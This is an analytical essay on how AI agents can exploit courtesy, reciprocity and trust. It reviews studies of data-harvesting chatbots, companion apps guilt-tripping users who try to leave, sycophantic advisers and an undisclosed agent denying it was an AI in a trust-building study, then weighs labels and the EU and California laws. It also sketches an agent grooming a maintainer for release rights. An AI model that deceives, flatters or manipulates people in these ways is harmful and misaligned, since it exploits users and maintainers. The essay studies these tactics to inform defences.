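The Matplotlib agent attacked a maintainer openly, which put people on their guard. A friendly agent gives them less reason to be careful. Suppose someone wants to slip harmful code into a small project and sets up an agent to win over its maintainer. The agent fixes a few bugs that nobody else wanted to work on, and the maintainer feels they owe it a prompt review. It consistently agrees with the maintainer's opinions about the project, so the maintainer thinks it has good judgment. It asks for permission to sort bug reports and, a month later, to publish releases. When the maintainer hesitates, it replies that it had hoped for more trust by now, and saying no starts to feel rude.

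This example is invented, but every step relies on a habit that usually serves people well with each other. People return favours, stay consistent with what they have agreed to, avoid hurting others, and rely on those who seem to understand them. Researchers have tested whether machines can exploit these habits, but mostly in private chats, and they have seldom measured courtesy itself. They have good evidence that a chatbot can get people to disclose things or comply with requests, and weaker evidence that courtesy is the reason.

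### Favours and confidences

Fogg and Nass's participants did more work for a computer that had helped them, and Moon's participants confided more in one that first displayed facts about itself. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone could use this tendency to collect personal data. Each of 502 people chatted with one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. The standard chatbots had no instructions to collect personal data. The "direct" ones asked for personal details at every turn. The "user-benefit" ones answered the person's question before asking for details. The "reciprocal" ones also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

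The reciprocal chatbot collected more information than the standard chatbot but less than the direct and user-benefit ones, and all of these differences were highly significant. Zhan and colleagues still consider reciprocity the winning strategy, because people trusted the reciprocal chatbot as much as the standard one and thought it less risky than the other two malicious ones. People also lied to it less. Among 40 people whose false answers the researchers could verify, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbots and only four to the reciprocal one. Someone stealing personal details might therefore prefer the reciprocal chatbot, even though it collects fewer of them.

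By a standard formula for this kind of test, the instructions account for about 44% of the variation in how participants ranked by the amount they disclosed. Much of that must come from simply asking for personal details, since the standard chatbot rarely did. The researchers also tried an optional form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on it, compared with over 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot. *From web forms to chatbots* (Adam and Benlian) describes websites replacing forms with chatbots to get users to disclose more.

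It is less clear that anyone felt indebted. The reciprocal chatbot mixed sympathy, stories and reassurance, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The stories were the closest to a confidence that people might feel obliged to return, but a few participants found them inauthentic. Nobody complained about the supportive tone. The researchers found signs of discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and in none with the reciprocal one. This suggests that a friendly manner makes prying feel safe, which is different from making people feel they owe an answer. Zhan and colleagues measured how strongly each participant tended to return favours, and used the scores to check that the groups were alike. Checking whether people with high scores told the reciprocal chatbot more would test felt debt more directly.

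People may also feel only weakly obliged to return a machine's favours. In the trust game, American players returned an AI's cooperation less than half as often as a human's. Someone who uses an agent to do favours in order to get something back would therefore do better if the agent passed for a person.

### From a small request to a larger one

Salespeople have long known that someone who has agreed to a small request is more likely to agree to a bigger one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. In the original experiment, published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked people for a small favour and, three days later, asked them to let researchers visit their homes. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) gives the results:

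| Before the large request, people had | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|
| carried out the small favour | 52.8% |
| agreed to the favour without carrying it out | 33.3% |
| become familiar with the researchers | 27.8% |
| had no contact with them | 22.2% |

The usual explanation is that people who have helped once come to see themselves as helpful and want to act that way. The percentages fit groups of 36, so 19 people agreed after doing the favour and eight agreed without earlier contact. The difference is 31 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The difference between doing the favour and only agreeing to it could be due to chance.

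The effect also appears with chatbots. In an online customer service experiment, people were more likely to give a chatbot feedback after agreeing to a smaller request from it. Feedback is a minor favour, so this is weak evidence that the same technique could persuade a maintainer to hand over control of a project.

Open-source projects can't refuse every request for more responsibility. A newcomer who fixes typos may later review other people's code and eventually publish releases, and Cro's "contributor poker" depends on some newcomers doing so. But a maintainer's agreement to an earlier request isn't evidence that the account can be trusted. Having let an agent sort bug reports is not a reason to let it publish releases, even if refusing would feel inconsistent.

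### When refusing feels rude

Many people are polite when they end a conversation, even with a program. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched three sets of conversations with chatbots and found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of them, and in more than half of the longest ones. Users don't need to say goodbye, since they can just close the app, but doing so reveals that they are about to leave.

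The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps responded to 200 goodbyes each. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies pressed the user to stay, for example by suggesting that it was too early to go or that leaving would hurt the companion. The rate for each of these apps ranged from 13.5% to 59%. The sixth, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this. A language model wrote the users' side of these conversations, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". The audit therefore doesn't show how people react.

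To find out how people react, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and send it a goodbye. The companion answered with a plain goodbye or with one of five manipulative replies modelled on those in the apps. People could then leave whenever they liked. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which someone had written back after a manipulative reply, and noted whether the person was polite:

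| The companion's reply | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent | Polite, among those who wrote back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | not coded |
| Hinted that it had something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 22% |
| Acted out holding the user back | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 44% |
| Demanded an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 39% |
| Complained that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 55% |
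| Claimed to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 54% |

Of these studies, this one comes closest to observing courtesy during manipulation. Some people reassured the companion that it had been good company while repeating that they had to go. Of those who wrote back, 43% were polite and 75% restated that they were leaving.

But politeness was most common after the replies that were least effective at keeping people in the chat. The hint worked best, and everyone who wrote back to it showed curiosity. In the statistical analysis, curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five replies. Guilt explained none of the effects. The researchers didn't code politeness after the plain goodbye, and they left out everyone who left without replying, so the figures can't show that politeness kept anyone there. The researchers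 could test this by giving half the participants a button that sends a polite goodbye and closes the chat. If those people left sooner, politeness would be a likely reason the others stayed longer.

If politeness does keep people in a conversation, it seems to do so for about half a minute. That could still matter on a forum. A maintainer who answers one last question from an agent after closing its request loses little time but reopens the discussion, and the agent can ask another question every day without embarrassment.

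People may not resent the tactics that work best on them. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people one of the exchanges and asked whether they would consider giving up the app. On a 100-point scale, intention to quit averaged 43 after the hint, 46 after a neutral ending, 70 after the companion claimed to need the user, and 74 after it acted out holding the user back. People saw the hint as more manipulative than the neutral ending, but it didn't increase their intention to quit.

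### Agreement mistaken for good judgment

People tend to trust an adviser more when it always agrees with them, even though such an adviser can't offer the new perspective they hoped for. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

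People who got the flattering version of the chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They rated the chatbot's competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The chatbot's instructions had fixed its opinion before anyone described a conflict, so its agreement wasn't evidence that they were right, but people still took it as a sign of good judgment.

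In another experiment, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and warmth separately. Participants imagined that they had behaved badly in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't, in either a warm or a neutral style. Agreement raised their sense of being in the right by two points and lowered their willingness to make amends by about a point and a half. The warm style made no detectable difference to either. An agent that always takes a member's side may therefore mislead them as much in a neutral style as in a warm one.

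These experiments compare approval with disapproval and have no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism that made people reconsider. In trials, the researchers found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The experiments also mostly measured what people intended to do, though participants' letters to the other person followed the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues report in the published version that 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

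Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", and in one experiment, people who thought their adviser more objective were swayed more. This could cause trouble in a community if, for example, two members are arguing about whether to drop support for an old version of Windows, and each privately asks an agent which of them is right. If the agent agrees with both, each returns to the thread believing that a neutral party has settled the matter.

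Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, cite earlier research in which flattery from a computer pleased people even when they recognised it as insincere. They also note that human flattery often has an audience, whereas an AI usually flatters one person in private. An agent in an online community can flatter people publicly or privately. If it publicly praises every decision a maintainer makes, other contributors may notice and joke about it, but if it does so in private messages, nobody else can point out the pattern.

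### A week of messages from a stranger

Romance scams combine these routes over weeks. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of whom had been trafficked and forced to do the work. Workers contact strangers, share invented confidences and become part of the strangers' daily routine. Senior staff then persuade the victims to invest in fake trading platforms. Victims often make a small investment first and can withdraw some of their supposed profits, which makes a larger investment seem reasonable.

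The researchers tested whether an AI could do the trust-building part. They told 22 participants they would message two partners for a week in a study of how relationships form online. One partner was a university staff member trained for six hours in the scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent that delayed its replies, made small typing errors and sometimes started conversations. Participants didn't know that one partner was a machine.

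Participants trusted the agent significantly more than the human (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. On the last day, the agent and the human each asked them to install a harmless app as a stand-in for an investment. The agent persuaded 46% of them, and the human persuaded 18%.

The study was small, with ten participants obliging the agent and four obliging the human. Each person dealt with both partners, so the strength of the result depends on how many obliged both. If all four who obliged the human also obliged the agent, a gap this large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03). If none of them did, it could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The partners also recommended different apps, for different reasons, and ten of the original 32 participants dropped out. The human partners were not experienced scammers, and they may not have been very keen to chat,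 since they were doing this as part of their jobs.

The study supports the claim that an undisclosed agent can win a stranger's trust in a week and get some people to comply with a small request. Participants praised the agent as a good listener who made them feel understood, which fits the idea that warmth leads to compliance. But the agent was also more talkative and more available, and the researchers didn't test a cold agent or one that asked on the first day, so the results don't show how much the week of friendship contributed.

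All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said that their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fully automated scam, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. If that changes, scammers may choose different victims. At present they drop people who have little money or reply slowly. If befriending someone costs $20 in labour and a successful scam brings in $1,000, continuing is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 2%. If an agent can do the same work for 50 cents, that threshold falls to 0.05%, and befriending almost anyone becomes profitable.

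### Followers, karma and shared history

In a community, an account can gather signs of goodwill from many people before it asks anyone for anything. In 2011, long before bots could hold a conversation, Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues reported on 102 automated Facebook accounts that sent friend requests for eight weeks. Strangers accepted 19% of the requests. When the bots then sent requests to friends of the people who had accepted, 59% accepted. People seem to have treated a mutual friend as a recommendation, although that friend had often checked no more carefully than they did.

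In 2012 Luca Maria Aiello and colleagues described an even simpler bot on aNobii, a social network for readers. It had a blank profile and did little except visit other members' pages, which notified them of the visit. More than 1,200 people wrote to it, and it became one of the most popular accounts on the site. When it later began recommending contacts, about half of the people who added a contact soon afterwards chose someone it had suggested. Many people responded to a visit, which is hardly a favour, as if somebody had taken an interest in them.

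Bots can also make one another look popular. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, from August 2023, describes more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, replied to and retweeted each other, and promoted dubious cryptocurrency sites. AI-text detectors couldn't tell them from human accounts, though their coordinated activity exposed them. A newcomer who sees 30 friendly replies under a post may not consider that one person could own all the accounts.

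More recent agents have earned goodwill from actual people. The Zurich accounts built up karma on r/ChangeMyView, and the Kai Gritun account cited its accepted pull requests when it offered maintainers paid services. These cases show that agents can acquire a reputation and that their owners may try to profit from it, but not how often people give in to a request because of that reputation.

A small gift from a stranger may have very little influence. Reddit users who received an award from a bot didn't go on to post more, and neither did those who received one from an apparent human. Months of useful work can earn more trust. In the best-known case in open source, which involved no AI as far as anyone knows, an account named Jia Tan spent more than two years sending helpful changes to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool that a single overstretched volunteer maintained. Other accounts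 complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in early 2024, released versions containing a hidden back door. An engineer noticed it because logging in to a computer took half a second longer than usual.

The maintainer had acted reasonably, since the help was real and the complaints seemed to come from frustrated users. The scheme took someone years of patient work, but an agent could play both the helpful newcomer and the impatient users with little effort. Yasseri and colleagues add that delegating to a machine can make dishonesty easier, because the machine may carry out instructions that a human helper would refuse.

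### Whether it helps to know that it is an AI

Participants in Zhan and colleagues' study knew they were talking to chatbots, and most still gave personal details to the malicious ones. A few used this knowledge to resist. One told the reciprocal chatbot that it had no need for the information because it was "just an AI". Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' study also knew, and many stayed after saying goodbye. Knowing therefore doesn't fully protect people. It may still have reduced how much they disclosed or how long they stayed, but neither study tested this by including a group that believed it was talking to a person.

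Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the same replies about an imagined conflict, telling half that a person had written them and half that an AI had. On a scale from 0 to 7, people rated the supposed AI about half a point lower for competence and a full point lower for integrity. But flattery had much the same effect on how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, whoever they thought had written it. The experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, people clearly can distrust a source and be swayed by it anyway, perhaps because it is pleasant to be told one is right, whoever says it.

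Knowing that an agent is an AI may help people more when the agent relies on their feeling obliged to it, because the machine penalty (people's tendency to cooperate less with machines) then protects them. A maintainer who feels they owe an agent nothing will find it easier to refuse when it asks for more access.

Gressel and colleagues' participants had no such protection because they didn't know the agent was an AI, and the researchers had instructed it to deny being one. In a separate test, the researchers gave three leading models the same kind of instruction and asked each model whether it was an AI in five different ways, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers admitted it. During the week, some participants briefly suspected the agent, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When it forgot a participant's name, it made an excuse about being forgetful, and the participant accepted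 it. One person became suspicious because its answers were so "nice and caring", and asked whether it was using AI to reply. It answered that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it.

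## What labels, reminders and less humanlike wording change

The participant who asked whether a caring stranger was using AI got a false answer. With an honest label, the participant would have known the truth from the start, but might still have been just as willing to install an app for that stranger. Researchers have tested several such notices and design changes. A good one would reduce misplaced trust without reducing the trust an agent deserves or making people hostile.

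### Labels on arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, asked 1,601 Americans for their views on a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after they read an AI-written message in favour of it. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

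The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was 0.1 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points smaller to 2.0 larger), so the label removed at most about a fifth of the effect. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so few could have overlooked it. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

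The label was flattering because it described the AI as an expert trained in US policy. A badge that just says "bot" might have a larger effect. The researchers also chose policies on which few people have firm opinions. For an agent that poses as a person, the human label is the better comparison. Messages with the AI label moved people 1.0 point less than messages with the human label, and 1.8 points less after the researchers excluded participants who didn't believe the label they saw. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the second came close, so the AI label could make messages slightly less persuasive.

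In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. Another saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and a banner during it. For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an instruction to hide that it was trying to persuade.

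| What people saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label gave people no new information, since 98% or 99% of every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. On a forum, where people and agents both post, many readers would learn something from a label. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment is closer to that situation, because among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message and only 31% thought an AI had. The label made no clear difference there either.

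### Labels on comfort and advice

Labels change how people feel about a reply. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports an experiment in which people received a reply from a human or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. The false labels let the researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of who people thought had written them. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the humans' replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which summarises the experiment, people felt equally heard by humans and by the AI when the labels were accurate, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

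*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* later repeated the finding about labels. An AI wrote all the replies in the experiment, but people found them more empathetic when the label named a human author. The more they suspected that this human had used AI to edit the reply, the less empathetic they found it. A volunteer on a support forum who polishes a reply with AI could therefore lose some of the credit for writing it.

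These findings are compatible with those on persuasion. A reader can assess an argument for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote it. But feeling heard depends on believing that somebody listened, so people feel less heard when a reply is labeled as AI-written. Earlier studies of labels disagreed partly because they measured different things. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. Gallegos and colleagues instead measured whether people's opinions changed, which can happen even when people consider an argument weak.

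If this explanation is right, a label should matter most when readers have to take the author's word for something, as with news headlines, which make claims without giving reasons. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether a human or an AI had written them, so the label reduced deserved trust in true headlines as well as misplaced trust in false ones.

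Labels also affected how people judged medical advice. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 participants rated advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label named an AI as the author instead of a human. Both differences were a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Ratings for advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI were no higher than for advice labelled as the AI's alone.

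Labeling the Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView as AI would probably have barely reduced how persuasive their arguments were, but it should have let readers see that their life stories were invented. Nobody has tested labels on this kind of personal testimony, although it is where undisclosed agents mislead people most.

People who trust a source less don't always rely on it less. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in three countries. Many kept using AI after serious errors because they felt it made them more capable. One user, who had received a made-up figure when he asked for investment advice, said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." A label that lowers such a person's opinion of an agent may not change how they use it.

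### Disclosing what an agent is trying to do

People in the third group of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment changed their views only about half as much as the others. They thought of more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative. This suggests that notices work better when they include an agent's purpose as well as its nature.

The researchers can't tell which part of the notice reduced the chatbot's influence. Reading that a chatbot has orders to hide its aim is more alarming than reading only that it has an aim, and a deployer writing the notice would be unlikely to disclose those orders. The notice may also have led people to give less weight to sound arguments. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and the researchers estimate that the notice reduced its influence on all 60 policies.

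Other warnings about purpose have had less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw one that also said this can harm relationships. Both warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but neither had a statistically significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

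Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings don't reduce the chatbot's influence, which is slightly stronger than their data support. They decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The confidence intervals for the two warnings' effects on how right people felt reach 0.19 and 0.20, so an effect that large remains possible. It would still be smaller than the quarter of a standard deviation that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found.

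A shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), had a similar result. The researchers warned some shoppers that a chatbot would promote certain products, and marked those products "Sponsored". The chatbot's success rate with these shoppers was 55.5%, which was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance.

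The successful notice was more specific than the others because it stated the position the chatbot would defend, so people knew which claims to resist. When a notice says only that the chatbot "may agree with you", people have to work out when that is happening. They may also find it easier to resist an argument about a policy than a compliment. For an agent on a software project, a specific notice might read: "This account belongs to a company that sells security reviews and is looking for customers." Members of r/ChangeMyView would learn little from a notice of persuasive intent, because everyone who replies there is trying to persuade.

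None of these notices made people very angry. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, anger averaged between 1.7 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale in all three groups. But people who read the instructions rated the chatbot five points colder out of 100, found the campaign behind it less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Disapproving of the owner is more sensible than insulting the program. People who know they are dealing with an AI don't necessarily become curt. Anwar and Georgalos found that players' messages contained no less social and emotional content when the partner was an AI.

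All these people were alone with a chatbot, whereas the Bluesky users who abused the agent Penny had an audience. A label shows such users which accounts to target, which may discourage owners from labeling their agents. Labels could also protect some people from abuse meant for machines, if others believed that unlabeled accounts were human.

### What honest disclosure costs

In the experiments, the researchers decided who saw a label and what it said. In a community, an agent's owner usually decides whether to label it, and owners with a lot to hide have little reason to do so.

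Labels on honest agents make hidden agents easier to mistake for people. Suppose a community has 900 people and 100 agents, and 80 of the agents carry labels. A random account has a 90% chance of being human, but a random account without a label has an almost 98% chance. Members are right to trust unlabeled accounts a little more, but they will also trust the 20 hidden agents more. If each hidden agent posts 50 times as often as the average person, the hidden agents write 1,000 posts for every 900 by humans. A member who assumes that a post without a label comes from a person would then be wrong more than half the time.

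In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI in their work earned less trust than people who said nothing. People lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use. The experiments covered people who use AI as a tool, and the penalty might differ for an agent that acts through its own account.

Together, these two results mean that whether a contributor benefits from disclosing AI use depends on how likely they are to be found out otherwise. Suppose that disclosing leads to 10 fewer accepted pull requests over a year, and being exposed leads to 30 fewer. Disclosing is then the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above one in three. Since people are hardly better than chance at recognising AI text, a contributor who cares only about getting work accepted may well keep quiet. Communities can make disclosure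 more attractive by penalising it less or by penalising concealment more.

The loss of trust is sometimes justified. A reviewer who learns that an AI wrote a patch may reasonably want to know whether anyone understands it. In other cases, the loss of trust can deprive people of a good partner, as it did with Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' bot.

The best reason for a community to label agents may be that labels help members decide where to put their effort, a benefit that studies of persuasion don't measure. A maintainer who knows that a newcomer is an agent can send two lines instead of a half-hour explanation. This saves most of the half hour even if the label doesn't change the maintainer's opinion of the code, and Singh and colleagues found no clear sign that labels affect reviewers' decisions about code.

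### Repeated reminders

People can easily forget a label shown at the start of a long exchange, which is the main reason to repeat it. They can also know that they are talking to a program and still believe it has a mind. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) told 1,100 people in ten countries that they would be chatting with an AI. After about four minutes of small talk on subjects such as food, 75% rated it as conscious or somewhat conscious.

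This result also gives a reason to doubt that reminders work. If people call a chatbot conscious minutes after learning that it is an AI, telling them again may not change their minds. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing this. They showed one group the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" throughout the conversation and detected no effect on trust, on how right people felt or on how willing they were to make amends.

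Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and communication, argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could do harm. People who seek out a chatbot to confide in generally know what it is, and some confide in it because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip. Repeated reminders could make an isolated person feel more alone if the chatbot is their only source of comfort.

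Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that people felt less heard when a reply was labeled as coming from an AI, which seems to support this. But Ibrahim and colleagues' banner didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for. The difference may be that the label told some people that a reply they would otherwise have credited to a person came from a machine, whereas the banner repeated what people could already tell. If so, a reminder mostly wouldn't hurt people, but it wouldn't help them either.

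However, Ibrahim and colleagues' participants were paid volunteers who each had one eight-turn conversation. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are concerned about people who have talked to the same companion for months, and no experiment here included such people. A reminder might hurt them because it is true and they would rather not think about it. Researchers could learn more by varying the reminders shown to existing users of a companion app and measuring their loneliness over several weeks, with support available for anyone in distress.

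The worry about lonely users matters less on a software project, where a small badge beside each of an agent's comments reminds people without interrupting them. The badge also helps readers who join a thread midway and missed the agent's introduction. A support forum has to be more careful, since its members may be as isolated as the people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have in mind. The forum could label an agent before its first reply, so that nobody confides in the agent thinking it is human and learns the truth later.

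### Names, faces and warm wording

A designer can remove the features that make an agent seem human instead of adding a notice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested this with another 2,400 people, in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. All of them knew they were talking to an AI. For some, the chatbot had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally and varied its response speed. For others, it had a robot emoji and wrote in a neutral style. Separately, the researchers made it either warm and curious about the user or factual and focused on the task.

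Compared with the plainest version, the human design raised ratings of how humanlike the chatbot seemed by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and the warm manner raised them by 0.18. Using both raised ratings by 0.39, roughly the sum of the two. A community that removed an agent's name and picture but kept its chatty manner might remove only about half of the combined effect.

Participants didn't trust the most humanlike version of the chatbot more than the least humanlike one. In a game with real stakes, they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, and they gave both versions practically the same amount. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants wrote more to the humanlike version, but it didn't seem more competent or intelligent to them, which may be why they didn't trust it more.

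The results behind these averages differed between countries. In Brazil, the humanlike versions made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, to see it as a friend and to say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with the human design but a factual manner had the opposite effects. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. Still, members of international projects may react to the same agent in opposite ways.

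The conversations were about everyday matters, so the study can't show what a warm manner does when an agent asks for the right to publish software. But its results fit earlier experiments, in which a human identity led people to give more support to a chatbot that kept making mistakes, and a human face kept them polite for longer. Humanlike cues seem to bring an agent more attention and goodwill but have less effect on how much people rely on it. A less humanlike agent might therefore save members time without making them check its work more carefully.

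An agent's wording is harder to change than its picture. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned whether it understood their point of view and 23% mentioned its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned a soul, morality or consciousness. Deleting phrases such as "I feel" would leave the flow, understanding and speed mostly unchanged, and making an agent worse at understanding people would be a bad way to make it seem less human.

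Replacing "I" with "the system" is one of the simplest changes. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* describes a test in which people click on a ready-made question, such as whether they can take two medicines together, and rate the answer for accuracy and risk. In a 2024 experiment of this kind with 2,165 Americans, Michelle Cohn and colleagues found that "I" made answers seem more accurate and less risky in only one context. Adding a voice raised accuracy ratings overall. Leaving out the voice might therefore reduce misplaced trust more than changing the pronoun.

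Other researchers change the whole tone of generated text. Myra Cheng and colleagues collected ways to make it less humanlike, partly by asking people to edit a system's replies. Cheng and two colleagues also adjusted a model to write in a less humanlike tone while keeping its performance. For example, instead of writing "I'm so sorry, I've been struggling with this one all day!", an agent could write "The patch fails on Windows. A corrected version follows." The agent then gives the maintainer what they need in fewer words, without claiming to have feelings.

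Companies may overestimate how much users would object to less humanlike wording. Cheng and two colleagues found that in many contexts people preferred the less humanlike of two replies. Yet 76% of the people in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study said they would like AI to be more humanlike than the chatbot they had just used. People may like the idea of a humanlike assistant but still prefer a plain answer when they have a task to finish.

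Letting members control an agent's manner may itself lead them to trust it more. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality as they talked. Participants came to see the chatbot as more humanlike and reported trusting it more, although they had no more reason to think its answers were right. The study was small and exploratory.

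### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers are the companies or people who develop an AI system and offer it or put it to use under their own name. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this requirement to bots on social networks and coding agents. Under the guidelines, an agent should also disclose whom it is acting for, and should identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. Calling it an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions isn't enough.

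Providers don't have to disclose that a system is AI when this is already obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. It covers a code-review chatbot that only professional developers can use. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that opens pull requests on a public project, because anyone there might mistake it for a person. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions and health advice, and wants systems to say they are AI whenever somebody asks.

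Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the marking requirement now applies to them too. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay didn't cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. A machine-readable mark can help a platform detect generated text, but a member reading a post won't see it.

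The rules leave several gaps for online communities:

- A person who reviews an AI's reply and sends it under their own name doesn't have to label it as an interaction with an AI. This leaves out many of the contributors who frustrated Zig's reviewers, at least if they read what they passed on.
- Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duties under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels.
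- Systems built and used solely for scientific research are exempt. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation, so an experiment like the one on r/ChangeMyView might be exempt too, though research ethics would still apply.

Article 50 also does not require a chatbot to disclose that it is trying to persuade someone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the EU already has a model for this in its political advertising rules, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they targeted the audience. They add that a disclosure of the chatbot's purpose would need to be binding and open to audit, because a deployer could lie.

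California's bot law, passed in 2018, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote in an election. Clearly disclosing the bot is enough to comply. The law puts no duty on platforms, and it defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or nearly all automated. The law does not cover an agent that poses as a person to win an argument or gain a maintainer's confidence, unless a sale or a vote is involved.

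California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. If they know a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is artificial and suggest taking a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue. As passed, the law doesn't require repeated reminders for adults or cover bots used only for customer service or technical assistance.

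Neither California law would have required the Matplotlib agent to identify itself, because it wasn't selling anything or offering companionship. It had identified itself anyway, on its own website. But Shambaugh didn't have the name of the person running it, which only the European guidelines would have called for.

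## What community and platform rules change

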